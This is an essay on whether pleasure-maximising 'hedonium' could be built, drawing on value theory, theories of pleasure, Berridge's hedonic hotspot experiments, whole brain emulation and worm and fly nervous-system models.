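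The woman's fear deepened her relief on the harbour wall and would have ruined a picnic. This difference doesn't show that McDowell is right, because a rule could allow for it by saying that fear improves an hour if the danger has just passed. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, has a similar example. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each time, our verdict changes in response to a fact that anyone could state.

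Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that good things must follow a pattern because people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples. A child hears adults call some things good, and before long applies the word to new cases much as they do. The best explanation, they argue, is that the child has picked up something the examples share. It need not be a single feature. Games may have no one feature in common, but perhaps every game has at least one of three features, and having at least one of them is itself a pattern. If good things had no pattern apart from being good, our agreement about new cases would be an extraordinary coincidence.

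Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If the pattern is very complicated, they have to explain how a child could learn it, and if it is simple, it is strange that nobody has stated it. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature common to all birds. People may also learn rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", together with a sense of when they don't apply. On McDowell's own account, learners come to share a way of life. Tsu's example is a grown man in colourful clothes dancing for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise filial piety, but a foreigner could watch the dance many times without understanding it.

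Rosch's findings do not help McDowell very much. They count against a simple shared feature, but a designer could use any pattern she could program. A computer could calculate closeness to a typical bird from plain descriptions, and it could apply rules of thumb with exceptions if someone can list the exceptions. The appeal to a shared way of life is harder to answer. Jackson, Pettit and Smith might say that the Chinese observer has a brain, and that a complete description of how it responds would describe the pattern. But observers make mistakes, and a description of their brains would include the mistakes. To remove them, someone would have to know which responses were correct, which is again an evaluative question.

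A convinced hedonist avoids part of this problem, because if pleasure is the only good, then good hours have pleasure in common. But the same problem may arise for pleasure itself. Väyrynen observes that psychological words such as "pain" might be shapeless too, in which case the brain states we call pain would have nothing in common that a neuroscientist could state without using psychological words. If "pleasure" is also shapeless, the brain states it refers to might still all play the same role in the minds that have them, and a designer could then try to build something else that played that role.

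Supervenience also supports copying, though less than it first appears to. It guarantees that a copy that matches the original hour in every respect is exactly as good, whether or not anyone can find the pattern. But any real copy differs from the original somewhere, and if goodness has no shape, the builder has no general rule for judging which differences are harmless. Shapelessness would therefore make descriptions less reliable and approximate copies harder to trust.

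### Illusionism and the project of building hedonium

Illusionists about consciousness hold that people are systematically mistaken about their own experiences. They think we are inclined to believe that our pains and pleasures are private and beyond description, when a sufficiently good science could describe everything about them.

In *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, the blogger jacktlab accepts that pain hurts and chocolate tastes good, but argues that under illusionism the hurting *is* a physical process, not something extra that the process produces. Asking which brain processes generate pleasure would then be like asking which bodily processes generate life, once you know about reproduction, self-regulation and the rest. jacktlab concludes that nothing unknowable prevents us from building hedonium, and that some kinds might be very simple. The post proposes that researchers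 gather the evidence on pleasure and pain, identify signs that a system has them, design prototypes and run the pleasant ones if that takes few resources.

jacktlab gives illusionism a probability of about 60 per cent. Even if it is true, it removes less of the designer's problem than one might expect. Ji and colleagues also explain ineffability entirely in physical terms, and on their model the woman's report still loses most of the information in her brain. That a complete description is possible does not mean that anybody has one. Illusionists also give a designer a new reason to distrust the woman's account. They think the brain keeps only a simplified sketch of its own activity, much as a map shows buildings as flat. A builder who worked from her list of relief, company, warmth and leisure would be working from the sketch.

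A commenter on the essay suggested that a general account of what pleasure does would be enough, without the intricate details of human pleasure, and that much of this account could be worked out by reflection alone. jacktlab replied that even a general account would have to be "pretty detailed". When asked how anyone could test whether hedonium was happy, jacktlab proposed identifying everything that causes people to report pleasure and checking whether the hedonium lacked any of it. This seems a sensible test, but a researcher would need a complete neuroscience and happy people to compare with the hedonium.

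Another commenter thought the essay had made illusionism sound too moderate. This commenter attributes a stronger version to the philosopher Keith Frankish, in which the felt qualities of experience do not exist and people only have the impression that they do. The project would then amount to building the smallest machine that falsely believes it feels pleasure, and a hedonist who values the feeling would have little reason to want one.

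jacktlab also acknowledges that a complete science of pleasure would leave open which parts of it matter morally. People laugh when they are pleased and most animals do not, yet few of us would conclude that an animal's pleasure is worthless. Illusionists have to decide which of the many things that go on in a pleased brain give us a reason to want more of it. This is the same difficulty as the woman's complete inventory without a rule, and nothing in illusionism resolves it.

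### Which details need a copy

A detailed enough copy keeps the breathing, the shade of the water as she saw it, the woman's skill with faces and whatever made the hour good. How long anyone would need the copy varies. Researchers might discover that matched breathing matters, and better instruments might record how the water looked to her. A designer could then write both into the specification, so an archived recording is enough for details like these.

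The woman's skill may be different, because a complete explanation of it could be as long as the recording. The designer would then gain nothing by describing the skill, and could save energy only by finding out that a happy mind does not need it.

More research might also uncover a rule for which details make an hour good. If McDowell is right, no such rule exists, and someone who already understands what a good hour is would have to judge each simplified design individually. That may work for small changes to a human life, since the woman could try an hour without the chips and say whether it was as good. But she could not try an hour without memory or language and then come back to compare.

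## Whether pleasure can be separated from the rest of an experience

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus to imagine a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster. The life would lack intelligence, memory, true opinion and the power to calculate, which are much the same things a designer of hedonium would like to leave out to save energy. Leaving them out loses nothing if whatever made the original state valuable can exist without them. Socrates tries to convince Protarchus that it cannot.

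### The jellyfish's life

Without memory, Protarchus could not recall that he had ever enjoyed himself. Without true opinion he could not think that he was enjoying himself, even while he was, and without calculation he could not expect to enjoy himself later. Socrates compares this life to that of an oyster or a *pleumon*. O'Reilly argues in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures* that the *pleumon*, often translated as a mollusc, was probably a jellyfish, which Greek writers thought barely superior to a plant. Protarchus has no answer. He does not want a life of thought without any pleasure either.

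Losing memory and foresight need not worry a hedonist very much. Socrates has promised Protarchus the greatest pleasures throughout his life, so Protarchus will always have pleasures at least as great as those of remembering and looking forward. People can also stay happy without knowing why. In 2010 Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed happy and sad films to five patients with severe amnesia, whose moods outlasted their memories of the films. But these patients had enough short-term memory to follow a film. It is harder to see how anyone could enjoy a tune if they forgot each note before hearing the next.

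O'Reilly thinks the loss of opinion is the most damaging. In another dialogue, the *Timaeus*, Plato describes pleasure as a strong return of the body to its natural condition. The change starts in one part of the body, and the animal feels pleasure only if the effect spreads to its mind. A jellyfish has no mind. On this reading, it has pleasures of a sort but cannot enjoy them, and Socrates has shown that a life without thought would not be pleasant for the creature living it.

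The stripped minds that Bostrom imagined, with little left but reward circuitry, could be in the same position. But Plato may require too much. A baby seems to enjoy milk without forming any opinion about whether she enjoys it. If so, someone has to feel a pleasure but need not be able to think about it, and a designer could leave out much of the mind that Protarchus wanted to keep.

### Why a list of good parts is not enough

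Even when somebody feels a pleasure, its value might depend on what comes with it. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole organic if its value differs from that sum. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object, which he considered very good. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness has little value by itself, since people are also aware of dull things.

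Suppose an unseen painting is worth 0, bare awareness is worth 0, and awareness of the painting is worth 10. A designer who values the parts separately and adds them up gets 0 instead of 10. If she instead adds up the value lost by removing each part, she gets 20, because removing either the painting or the awareness loses all 10, so this method is wrong too.

Moore distinguishes a part of a good thing from a means to it. The bus that took the woman to the harbour was a means, and her hour would have been just as good if she had walked. Her daughter's company may have been part of what was good. If so, an hour without it is a different thing, whose value nobody has yet judged. But a part of a valuable whole need not be valuable in itself. A designer could therefore correctly decide that memory is not good in itself, and then mistakenly delete it from a state that was good only because it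 included memory.

*Intrinsic value* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, summarises Moore's test for intrinsic value as asking what value a thing would have if it existed absolutely alone. A judge could apply this test to the whole harbour hour. If she applies it to each of the hour's parts separately, she learns nothing about how they combine. Ten parts have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), including each part alone, and she has tested only ten.

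A list also leaves out how the parts are related. The woman was relieved *about* her daughter. A builder working from the list "relief, company, warmth, leisure" could include every item and still give someone relief about a cancelled exam, in the company of a daughter who had never been ill.

Moore's principle does not imply that copying is always best. He thought that adding something bad to a good whole might conceivably improve it, but also that a bad part can make a whole much worse, so removing some parts could be an improvement. He also does not show how often the value of a whole differs greatly from the sum of the values of its parts. If the values of most parts of an experience simply add up, a designer might find the few important combinations by trial and error.

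A strict hedonist will reject the principle as Moore stated it, because she thinks an hour is exactly as good as the pleasure in it. But she still has to ask whether the pleasure itself depends on the combination. The chips tasted better in the sun, and they might have had hardly any taste in the hospital the previous afternoon. She also needs to know whether pleasure could exist absolutely alone, as the isolation test requires her to imagine, and that depends on what pleasure is.

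### One feeling, or the volume of every feeling

Hedonium would be easiest to build if pleasure were a separate feeling. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, attributes this view to Bentham and calls it split experience theory. He compares it to having a thermometer in the head. Sunbeams and boiling water both raise the mercury in a thermometer, and similarly a massage and a novel both raise a person's hedonic level, which she feels in addition to feeling the massage or following the plot. A designer could then leave out the massage and the novel and keep the hedonic level at its maximum.

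Moen collects several objections to the view that pleasure is a separate feeling. Stuart Rachels points out that someone who jams a finger seems to feel a single thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in mood. The psychologist Karl Duncker made a similar point about wine. Drinking it causes pleasure, but the taste does not cause a further experience of pleasure, because the enjoyable taste is the pleasure. And if pleasure were a separate feeling, an intense one should distract people from what they were enjoying, but it usually holds their attention there. Moen also suggests eating a chocolate bar while pinching a finger. If both sensations are mild, he finds, you can feel pleasure in one place and pain in the other, which is hard to explain if you have only one overall level of pleasure or pain at a time.

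A further objection is that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share any feeling. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl, 2023) reports a reply from philosophers who believe in a distinctive feeling of pleasure. They argue that people make gross mistakes about their own experiences, and so might fail to notice a feeling that all these pleasures share. That is possible, but a designer who relied on it would be planning to produce, on a vast scale, a feeling that nobody can identify.

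Moen prefers what he calls dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are the two ends of a scale along which experiences vary. He borrows an analogy with loudness from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, a chirping bird and falling rain sound nothing like each other, yet we can say which is loudest. Loudness is not another sound, and nobody could record it by itself. Duncker likewise called pleasure "essentially incomplete", because there always has to be some particular experience that is pleasant. Moen adds that "pleasure" is an abstraction, as "heat" is when we ignore which object is hot.

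If Moen is right, pure pleasure is impossible, but a stripped-down design might still work. A simple experience might be more pleasant than a complex one, just as a foghorn is louder than a string quartet. A designer could look for the experience that can be most pleasant for the energy it takes, perhaps a faint hum or a patch of colour, and make it as pleasant as possible.

Whether this would work depends on which experiences can be pleasant, and how pleasant each can become. Duncker thought that any kind of experience could be pleasant, but Moen doubts that the feeling of a burn ever could be. Moen's account leaves open whether simple experiences can be more than mildly pleasant. If they can't, the designer might need something as rich as the harbour hour to reach its level of joy. Moen speculates that the first experience any animal had was a pleasure or a pain, since consciousness could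 have helped it survive only by attracting it to some things and repelling it from others. If he is right, some degree of pleasure needs very little else in the experience, though nobody knows how intense such an animal's pleasure could have been.

### Being pleased about something

Attitudinal theories of pleasure would make hedonium harder to strip down. Fred Feldman holds that a person takes pleasure in a state of affairs if she enjoys it, is glad of it or is delighted by it, and that she must also believe it is the case. The woman on the harbour wall is pleased that her daughter is out of hospital, so her mind must be able to represent a daughter and a hospital. A stripped mind could perhaps be pleased about something simpler, such as its own existence, but it would still need beliefs.

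Buscicchi and van der Deijl argue that some pleasures are not about anything. They imagine Emily, who wakes up cheerful after days of gloom. If asked what she is cheerful about, she can sensibly answer "nothing", whereas it would make no sense to say that she believes something but nothing in particular. An attitudinalist might reply that Emily is cheerful about everything, or about life in general. Buscicchi and van der Deijl respond with the rarer case of experienced meditators, some of whom report bliss in states of consciousness that otherwise seem to have no content, and so include no awareness of a world to be pleased about.

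Theories that define pleasure by desire face a different problem. Moen asks whether you desire pancakes because they are pleasant or whether they are pleasant because you desire them. Most of us would say we desire them because they are pleasant. But if being pleasant just meant being desired, "I want them because they're pleasant" would mean only that I want them because I want them. These theories do easily explain how an adult can love the coffee she hated as a child, even if it tastes the same, because she has come to want that taste. Moen replies that the same taste can move along the scale of pleasantness.

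A designer who does not know whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude has a reason to keep both the warm feeling and the approving beliefs. Copying a whole brain would keep both.

### Mill's ranking and a test of it

Mill ranked the pleasures of the mind above those of the body because he thought people who know both would not give up the higher pleasures for any quantity of the lower. If he is right, and removing the intellect leaves only lower pleasures, then a designer of hedonium cannot make up for the loss by using efficiency gains to produce more pleasure.

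Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, objected that a consistent hedonist cannot prefer the less pleasant of two experiences because of some other quality it has. Mill can avoid this objection if higher pleasures are more *pleasant*, and Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, read him that way. They suggest that neuroscience might then provide evidence for or against him. On what they call the dissimilarity view, the pleasantness of an opera is a different kind of thing from the pleasantness of cold lemonade, so one would expect different brain activity to underlie each. On the rival "bolt-on" view, the brain adds the activity of one pleasure system to whatever else it is doing, such as listening or drinking.

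Crisp, a philosopher, and Kringelbach, a neuroscientist, favour the bolt-on view. They rely on a 2015 review by Kringelbach and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, which describes brain-imaging studies where food, sex, addictive drugs, music, art and the company of friends produced "strikingly similar patterns" of activity. The shared network includes parts of the prefrontal cortex and, deeper in the brain, the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the amygdala. Crisp and Kringelbach add that evolution tends to reuse existing mechanisms, and that a shared system would help an animal weigh one pleasure against another.

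This is weaker evidence against Mill than it looks, because each point in a typical brain scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two pleasures could activate the same point while using different cells. The shared activity might also reflect how much people want something or attend to it, rather than how pleasant it is. Crisp and Kringelbach themselves consider whether thought transforms a pleasure when the two occur together, so that the result is more than the sum of its parts. They doubt it, partly because music and lemonade seem to them to feel good in "pretty much exactly the same" way, but they concede that neuroscience cannot yet settle the matter.

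### Liking, wanting and hotspots

Experiments on animals can separate liking from wanting in ways that a scan cannot. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues measure how much a rat likes a taste by these movements, and how much it wants food by its efforts to get it.

To test the common view that the neurotransmitter dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed the neurons in rats that supply dopamine to the nucleus accumbens and the region around it. The rats stopped eating and had to be tube-fed to survive, but they licked their lips at the taste of sugar as much as before. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward but showed no sign of liking it more.

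A designer who copied the dopamine system, believing it produced pleasure, might fill the universe with craving instead. Buscicchi and van der Deijl also use the separation of wanting from liking to argue against philosophers who define pleasure as the satisfaction of desire. Those philosophers can reply that dopamine-driven craving is not the kind of desire they mean.

Berridge's group then tried to increase liking by injecting tiny amounts of an opioid drug into different parts of the nucleus accumbens. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug doubled or tripled the lip-licking that sugar produced. In most of the surrounding tissue, it made the rats eat more without making them like the sugar more. The group found a similar "hedonic hotspot" in the ventral pallidum. The two hotspots work together. When the researchers blocked one, stimulating the other no longer increased liking.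 Rats with damage to the ventral pallidum reacted to sugar as if it were disgusting.

These results suggest that the most important parts of the pleasure system are small, which is encouraging for someone who hopes to strip a brain down to that system. But whether the hotspots produce pleasure depends on what the rest of the brain is doing. Activity in some of the same regions has the opposite effect when an animal feels threatened or has eaten its fill.

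Facial reactions to taste may also be a poor measure of pleasure. Babies born without most of their forebrain make the same faces at sweet and bitter tastes as other babies do. Either a brainstem is enough to enjoy sugar, which would help the designer, or these reactions can occur without enjoyment. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction, to leave open whether the animal consciously feels pleasure. The designer has to settle that question, because on most accounts a reaction that nobody feels has no value.

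### A gloss with nothing beneath it

Kringelbach and Berridge describe pleasure as an additional "hedonic gloss" that dedicated brain systems apply to a sensation, and conclude that it is never merely a sensation or a thought. The word "gloss" could mean something like varnish, which can exist without the table it coats, or something like the smoothness of a polished table, which can't exist without the table. Pleasure is like the varnish on Bentham's theory and like the smoothness on Moen's.

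Finding a separate system in the brain that produces pleasure would not show that pleasure can exist on its own. An engineer can remove a radio's volume control, but the control makes no sound by itself. The bolt-on view could therefore be true of the brain even if Moen is right about experience. The designer needs evidence of a pleasure that occurs without being the pleasure of anything.

The hotspot experiments do not show that pleasure can exist without a sensation, because the rats always had sugar on their tongues when the researchers measured their reactions. The drug made an existing taste more pleasant. Much of the other evidence that feeling and sensation can be separated concerns sensations that have lost their feeling. In 2025, for example, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues at Stanford University reported an experiment in which they puffed air at the eyes of hospital patients who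 had electrodes in their brains. The patients found the puffs unpleasant and tried to keep their eyes shut. After a dose of ketamine, they still blinked at each puff but minded it much less. This shows that a sensation can persist without much of its unpleasantness, whereas a designer of hedonium needs pleasure that can exist without the sensation.

In a closer case, from 1998, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the brain of a sixteen-year-old girl while looking for the source of her epileptic seizures. At one spot the current made her laugh and feel amused, and a stronger current made her laugh for longer. She gave a different reason each time, depending on what she was doing. She said that a picture of a horse was funny, or that the doctors were funny because they were standing around. The current seems to have produced amusement that could be about almost any object, as Duncker would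 have predicted. This suggests that the designer could choose an object that takes very few resources. But the girl may instead have felt amusement about nothing and made up a reason when the doctors asked for one.

The blissful meditators may be the best evidence that pleasure can exist almost alone. If their reports are accurate, a person can feel intense pleasure with hardly anything else in her experience. Moen could say that she is still aware, and that her awareness is what is pleasant. Either way, most of what the woman felt on the harbour wall would be unnecessary for pleasure. But meditators describe these states from memory and may have forgotten some of what they contained. The meditator also has an entire working brain, changed by years of practice. She may notice no memories or thoughts while the systems that usually produce them are still active, and the bliss might stop if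 someone removed those systems. To find out, researchers would have to switch the systems off one at a time, then ask her what she had felt after switching them back on.

### Could pleasure be simple after all?

Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies the nature of experience, thinks that neuroscientists have been studying valence at the wrong level. In his view, it is probably a simple property of conscious systems, and it looks complicated because we have studied it only in complicated brains. He accepts that valence in the human brain is extremely complicated. Neuroscientists cannot say what makes a region a pleasure centre, and paracetamol dulls pleasure as well as pain. Opioids may play a part in liking even in a worm with 302 neurons, while dopamine, which makes mammals seek rewards, seems to promote avoidance in some insects.

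An experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gives his diagnosis some support. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the microprocessor of an early games machine, whose workings engineers understand completely. They disabled the transistors one at a time in a simulation of the chip, and found that losing certain ones stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not the other games, although no transistor is dedicated to running *Donkey Kong*. The methods produced intricate findings but missed the fairly simple principles on which the chip works. Intricate findings about pleasure therefore do not prove that pleasure is intricate, nor do they suggest that it is simple.

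A critic who debated the question with Johnson compared pleasure to pesticide regulation in the United States, which involves a federal agency, other agencies, the states, and even schools and golf courses that make their own decisions. All of these are real, but there is no further fact about which of them is the true pesticide regulation. If pleasure is like that, there may be no definite answer to whether a stripped mind feels it. The designer could say only that her machine resembles a happy brain in certain ways, and somebody would have to decide whether the resemblance was close enough. Johnson replies that electricity might once have seemed just as open to interpretation, and that nobody could have built a transistor without a correct theory of it.

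To support his claim, Johnson would need a formula that takes a description of a conscious system and gives its valence. He proposes that valence corresponds to symmetry in a mathematical object that represents the whole experience. A convincing formula would have to fit pleasures as different as lemonade and relief, and predict results that nobody had used in devising it, such as which new drug or pattern of stimulation would make people feel better. It would be more impressive still if a formula worked out from human brains correctly predicted what an octopus, which has a very different nervous system, would seek and avoid. If the formula needed another correction for every new species or kind of pleasure, that would favour the critic.

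All these tests rely on what people say or what animals do, so they would be least informative about a stripped mind that could neither speak nor act. A simple property may also require a complicated system. The temperature of a gas is a simple quantity, proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but only a large collection of molecules has a temperature. Similarly, if valence is a simple property of conscious systems, the designer still has to find out how much of a brain a conscious system requires. This matters for Johnson's proposal, for example, because a salt crystal is far more symmetrical than anything in the woman's head, but its symmetry would give it no pleasure unless it were conscious.

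## What a faithful copy has to include

A builder who does not know how much of a brain a conscious system requires could copy the whole brain. He would still have to choose a level of detail and decide how much of the person's surroundings and past to copy, such as the harbour, the daughter and the years behind them. If he plans to run the same hour a trillion times, he also needs to know whether the repeats add anything of value.

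### Eleven levels of detail

People who hope to emulate brains must also decide how much detail to copy. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the hypothetical technology of scanning a brain and running a faithful software model of it. They define an emulation as a model with all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation as a model with only some of them. An emulation must match the brain's internal chain of causes as well as its outward behavior, while a simulation may match only the behavior. By this definition, each energy-saving lookup table in Bostrom's later example would turn a small part of an emulation into a simulation.

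The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from coarse to fine:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | What the brain computes, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
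| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | How proteins join into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

At level 10 a builder needs vast computing power, but most of the facts he needs are simple, such as where each molecule is. Level 1 takes little computing power, but he has to understand what the brain is doing. The table therefore runs from near idealised abstraction at the top to near faithful reproduction at the bottom. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need details from level 8 or 9.

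A builder can leave out the finest level of detail only if the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its bits, without tracking the current in every wire, because small changes in the current do not change the bits. A turbulent fluid cannot be predicted this way, because its smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is like the computer in this respect, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if it were not. They also mention a worrying experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could change an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

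They do not expect an emulation to repeat everything the original did. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy will soon drift from the original. But brains are noisy, and if the errors in the model are smaller than the noise, the copy will do something the original might have done. This is good enough for someone who wants to go on living as an emulation, but less useful to someone who wants one particular hour. The copied woman might not think of the old joke, or might worry more about her daughter. The builder chose the hour because it was her happiest, so most of the hours she could have had instead would probably be less happy. To get the hour he wants, he might have to run the emulation many times, keep the sequence of random numbers that produced the best result, and reuse it every time.

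A hedonist most needs to know how much detail a copy must include to feel what the original feels, and the workshop's poll does not settle this. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several kinds of success, from a complete list of the brain's parts to an emulation that behaves like one particular individual. Further up the scale is "mind emulation", which has the same kind of subjective experience as the original. They set this aside because of the difficulties consciousness raises, but a hedonist cannot, since she places no value on behaviour without feeling. Finer details may stop affecting behaviour at one level and feeling at another.

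Mind emulation also assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. If that is false, a software copy will feel nothing, however detailed it is. A physical copy, made of the same molecules in the same arrangement, would avoid the problem, but it would use at least as much energy as a brain.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later criticised its report in the MIRI interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said that the report dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out how an unknown component behaves from its inputs and outputs. Koene thinks this problem is fundamental to deciding which level of detail an emulation needs. Research on a very small worm suggests that his concern is justified.

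### Worms and flies

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the early reconstruction had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord. If wiring determined what a nervous system does, a good enough map would let us predict how a signal spreads from one neuron to the rest.

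Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested whether the worm's wiring map predicts how its neurons respond to one another. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to light and glowed more brightly when active. In 113 of these worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time and watched the others, which gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They also built a model from the wiring map to predict each response.

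Randi and colleagues found that the model's predictions were less accurate than simply assuming the average response for every pair. Many pairs with a direct connection on the map had no detectable connection in practice, while other neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response. The researchers then adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to fit their measurements as well as possible. The agreement improved but was still poor.

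Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside their wiring, by releasing chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that could not release these chemicals normally, and found that the wiring predicted the mutants' signals somewhat better. They identified 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through these chemicals.

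This matters for pleasure in particular, because the brain's own opioids are neuropeptides. The opioid drug that made Berridge's rats like sugar more acted on the same receptors as those neuropeptides. A copy of only the rats' wiring could leave out part of what made the sugar pleasant.

He might not need to copy every molecule, though. Randi and colleagues built another model from their measurements of how each neuron responded when another was active. The model didn't represent neuropeptides, but the measured responses included their effects, and it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the models based on wiring did. A fairly coarse copy can therefore capture the effect of a fine detail if somebody has measured that effect in a living brain, but a scan of a dead brain might miss it.

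The experiment has some weaknesses. The engineered worms moved at less than a quarter of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may have been unusual in other ways. The model built from the wiring also relied on guesses about how quickly neurons respond. And chemicals can drift across a worm's head much more easily than across a human brain, so chemical signals might be slower or weaker in us.

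The fruit fly is a more hopeful case for abstraction. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 of its neurons with a very simple model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives into a total that gradually decays, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the strength of each connection from a wiring map, and used predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits. The only number left to adjust was how much a single synapse changes the voltage of the next neuron.

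A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. The researchers used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would make a fly do this when stimulated, then tested the predictions on real flies. Of the 11 types predicted to work, 10 did. Of the 95 predicted not to work, 4 did. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, though predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 87 per cent. Still, finding 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm, is impressive for such a crude model. The wiring clearly mattered, because when the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, simulated sugar activated the motor neuron for the proboscis in only one run out of a hundred.

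The model also gets some neurons wrong. It predicted that Usnea neurons play no part in feeding, but they do, and a further experiment suggested that they depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Phantom neurons inhibit other neurons, but every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so when only Phantom neurons are stimulated, they have no activity to suppress.

Shiu and colleagues successfully abstracted one reaction to sugar. They tested only which neurons move the proboscis, so nobody knows whether their model preserves a fly's enjoyment of sugar, if flies enjoy it at all. Moving the proboscis is weak evidence of enjoyment, as lip-licking is in Berridge's rats.

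### How far anyone is from copying a person

Copying a human brain at the grain the workshop favoured is still far off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle. The report says it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture the brains of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which compares 12 landmark simulations, rates them strong on connectivity but says researchers have done little to check them against behaviour. Some simulations already approach the size of a human brain, but *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that they use simplified biophysics.

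Even the wiring map is expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, and having people check the traced neurons would cost another 7 to 21 billion, or 100 to 300 dollars per neuron. The woman on the harbour wall has about 86 billion neurons. Even at one dollar per neuron, a map of her brain would cost 86 billion dollars, and it would not include her neuropeptides. In 2026, forty years after biologists published the worm's wiring, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* called for maps of the molecules in whole brains as well, starting with the same worm.

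A copy can also omit whole pieces of a brain and still count as complete. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a "whole brain" as at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume, which is sensible for a young field. But 5 per cent of a mouse's brain is more than 20 cubic millimetres, and the hotspot where Berridge's group increased liking in rats was about one cubic millimetre. A builder of hedonium could therefore meet this definition and leave out the hotspots entirely.

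### Four Napoleons

Suppose the builder copies the whole brain correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and parts of the body is enough to produce accurate behaviour, but the brain still needs something to see and hear. The builder could record the signals that reached the woman's brain during her hour and play them to the copy. This works only while the copy does exactly what the woman did. If the copy makes a different joke, the recorded daughter will laugh at the wrong moment. A daughter who can respond properly may need a mind of her own, and the builder would then have to simulate two people to reproduce one person's happy hour.

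Armstrong had a deeper reason for thinking that a copy needs surroundings. He started from John Searle's argument that no computer program understands anything just by running. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for rearranging the symbols. Armstrong agreed that rearranging symbols is not enough for meaning, but thought that Searle had drawn the wrong conclusion about which minds have it. He compared four cases:

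- Napoleon directs his troops at Waterloo.
- A robot takes Napoleon's place, thinks as he did and gives the same orders.
- A virtual Napoleon commands virtual troops in a simulation of the battle.
- Radiation from a black hole happens to form a brain that lasts for a day and, by coincidence, goes through exactly the thoughts that Napoleon had. Physicists call a brain that forms by chance like this a Boltzmann brain.

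The same symbols change in the same ways in all four cases. Searle would separate the first case from the rest because only it involves a living brain, whereas Armstrong separates the fourth, whose mind he calls "literally insane". The first three minds have thoughts that correspond to a real or virtual battle. They can predict what will happen if they order a charge, then find out whether they were right. The fourth mind has no battle around it, and its surroundings will almost certainly destroy it without it having predicted anything like that.

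He then considers the simplest possible hedonium, a program that sets a counter called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" forever. The program seems happy only because of the label its programmer chose. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would appear to announce ultimate suffering.

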